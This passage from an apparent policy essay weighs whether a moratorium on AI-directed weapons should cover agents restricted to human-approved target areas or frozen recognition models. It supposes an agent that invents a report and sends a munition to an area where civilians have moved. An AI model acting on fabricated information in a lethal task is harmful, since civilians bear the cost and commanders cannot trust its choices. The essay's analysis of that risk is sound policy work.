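The second step doesn't account for limits placed on the function from outside. If the search-area agent can choose only among ten human-approved areas, it can't send the munition to an eleventh, even if it invents a report. Cummings's moratorium would still forbid this use, because the agent would be directing a weapon. A supporter of the moratorium could answer that civilians may have moved into one of the ten areas since it was approved, and that the agent might choose that area because of a report it invented. The approved list limits the harm but doesn't make the agent's choice among the areas reliable.

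The word "predict" is as ambiguous here as in the ICRC's test for unlawful weapons. If researchers had to predict only how often hallucinations occur under stated conditions, rather than each individual hallucination, repeated trials could eventually meet the standard for some narrow tasks.

A general ban goes further than the evidence warrants for a frozen recogniser, because testers can measure its errors within an operating envelope. Refusal is the better decision today for a weapon that keeps learning during its mission or an agent free to choose its own targets, since even the narrower claims about agents rest on methods that researchers have not validated in military use. An army could reconsider if developers froze the weapon's weights or limited the agent to approved choices, because testers would then have a stable system or a limited set of actions to test.
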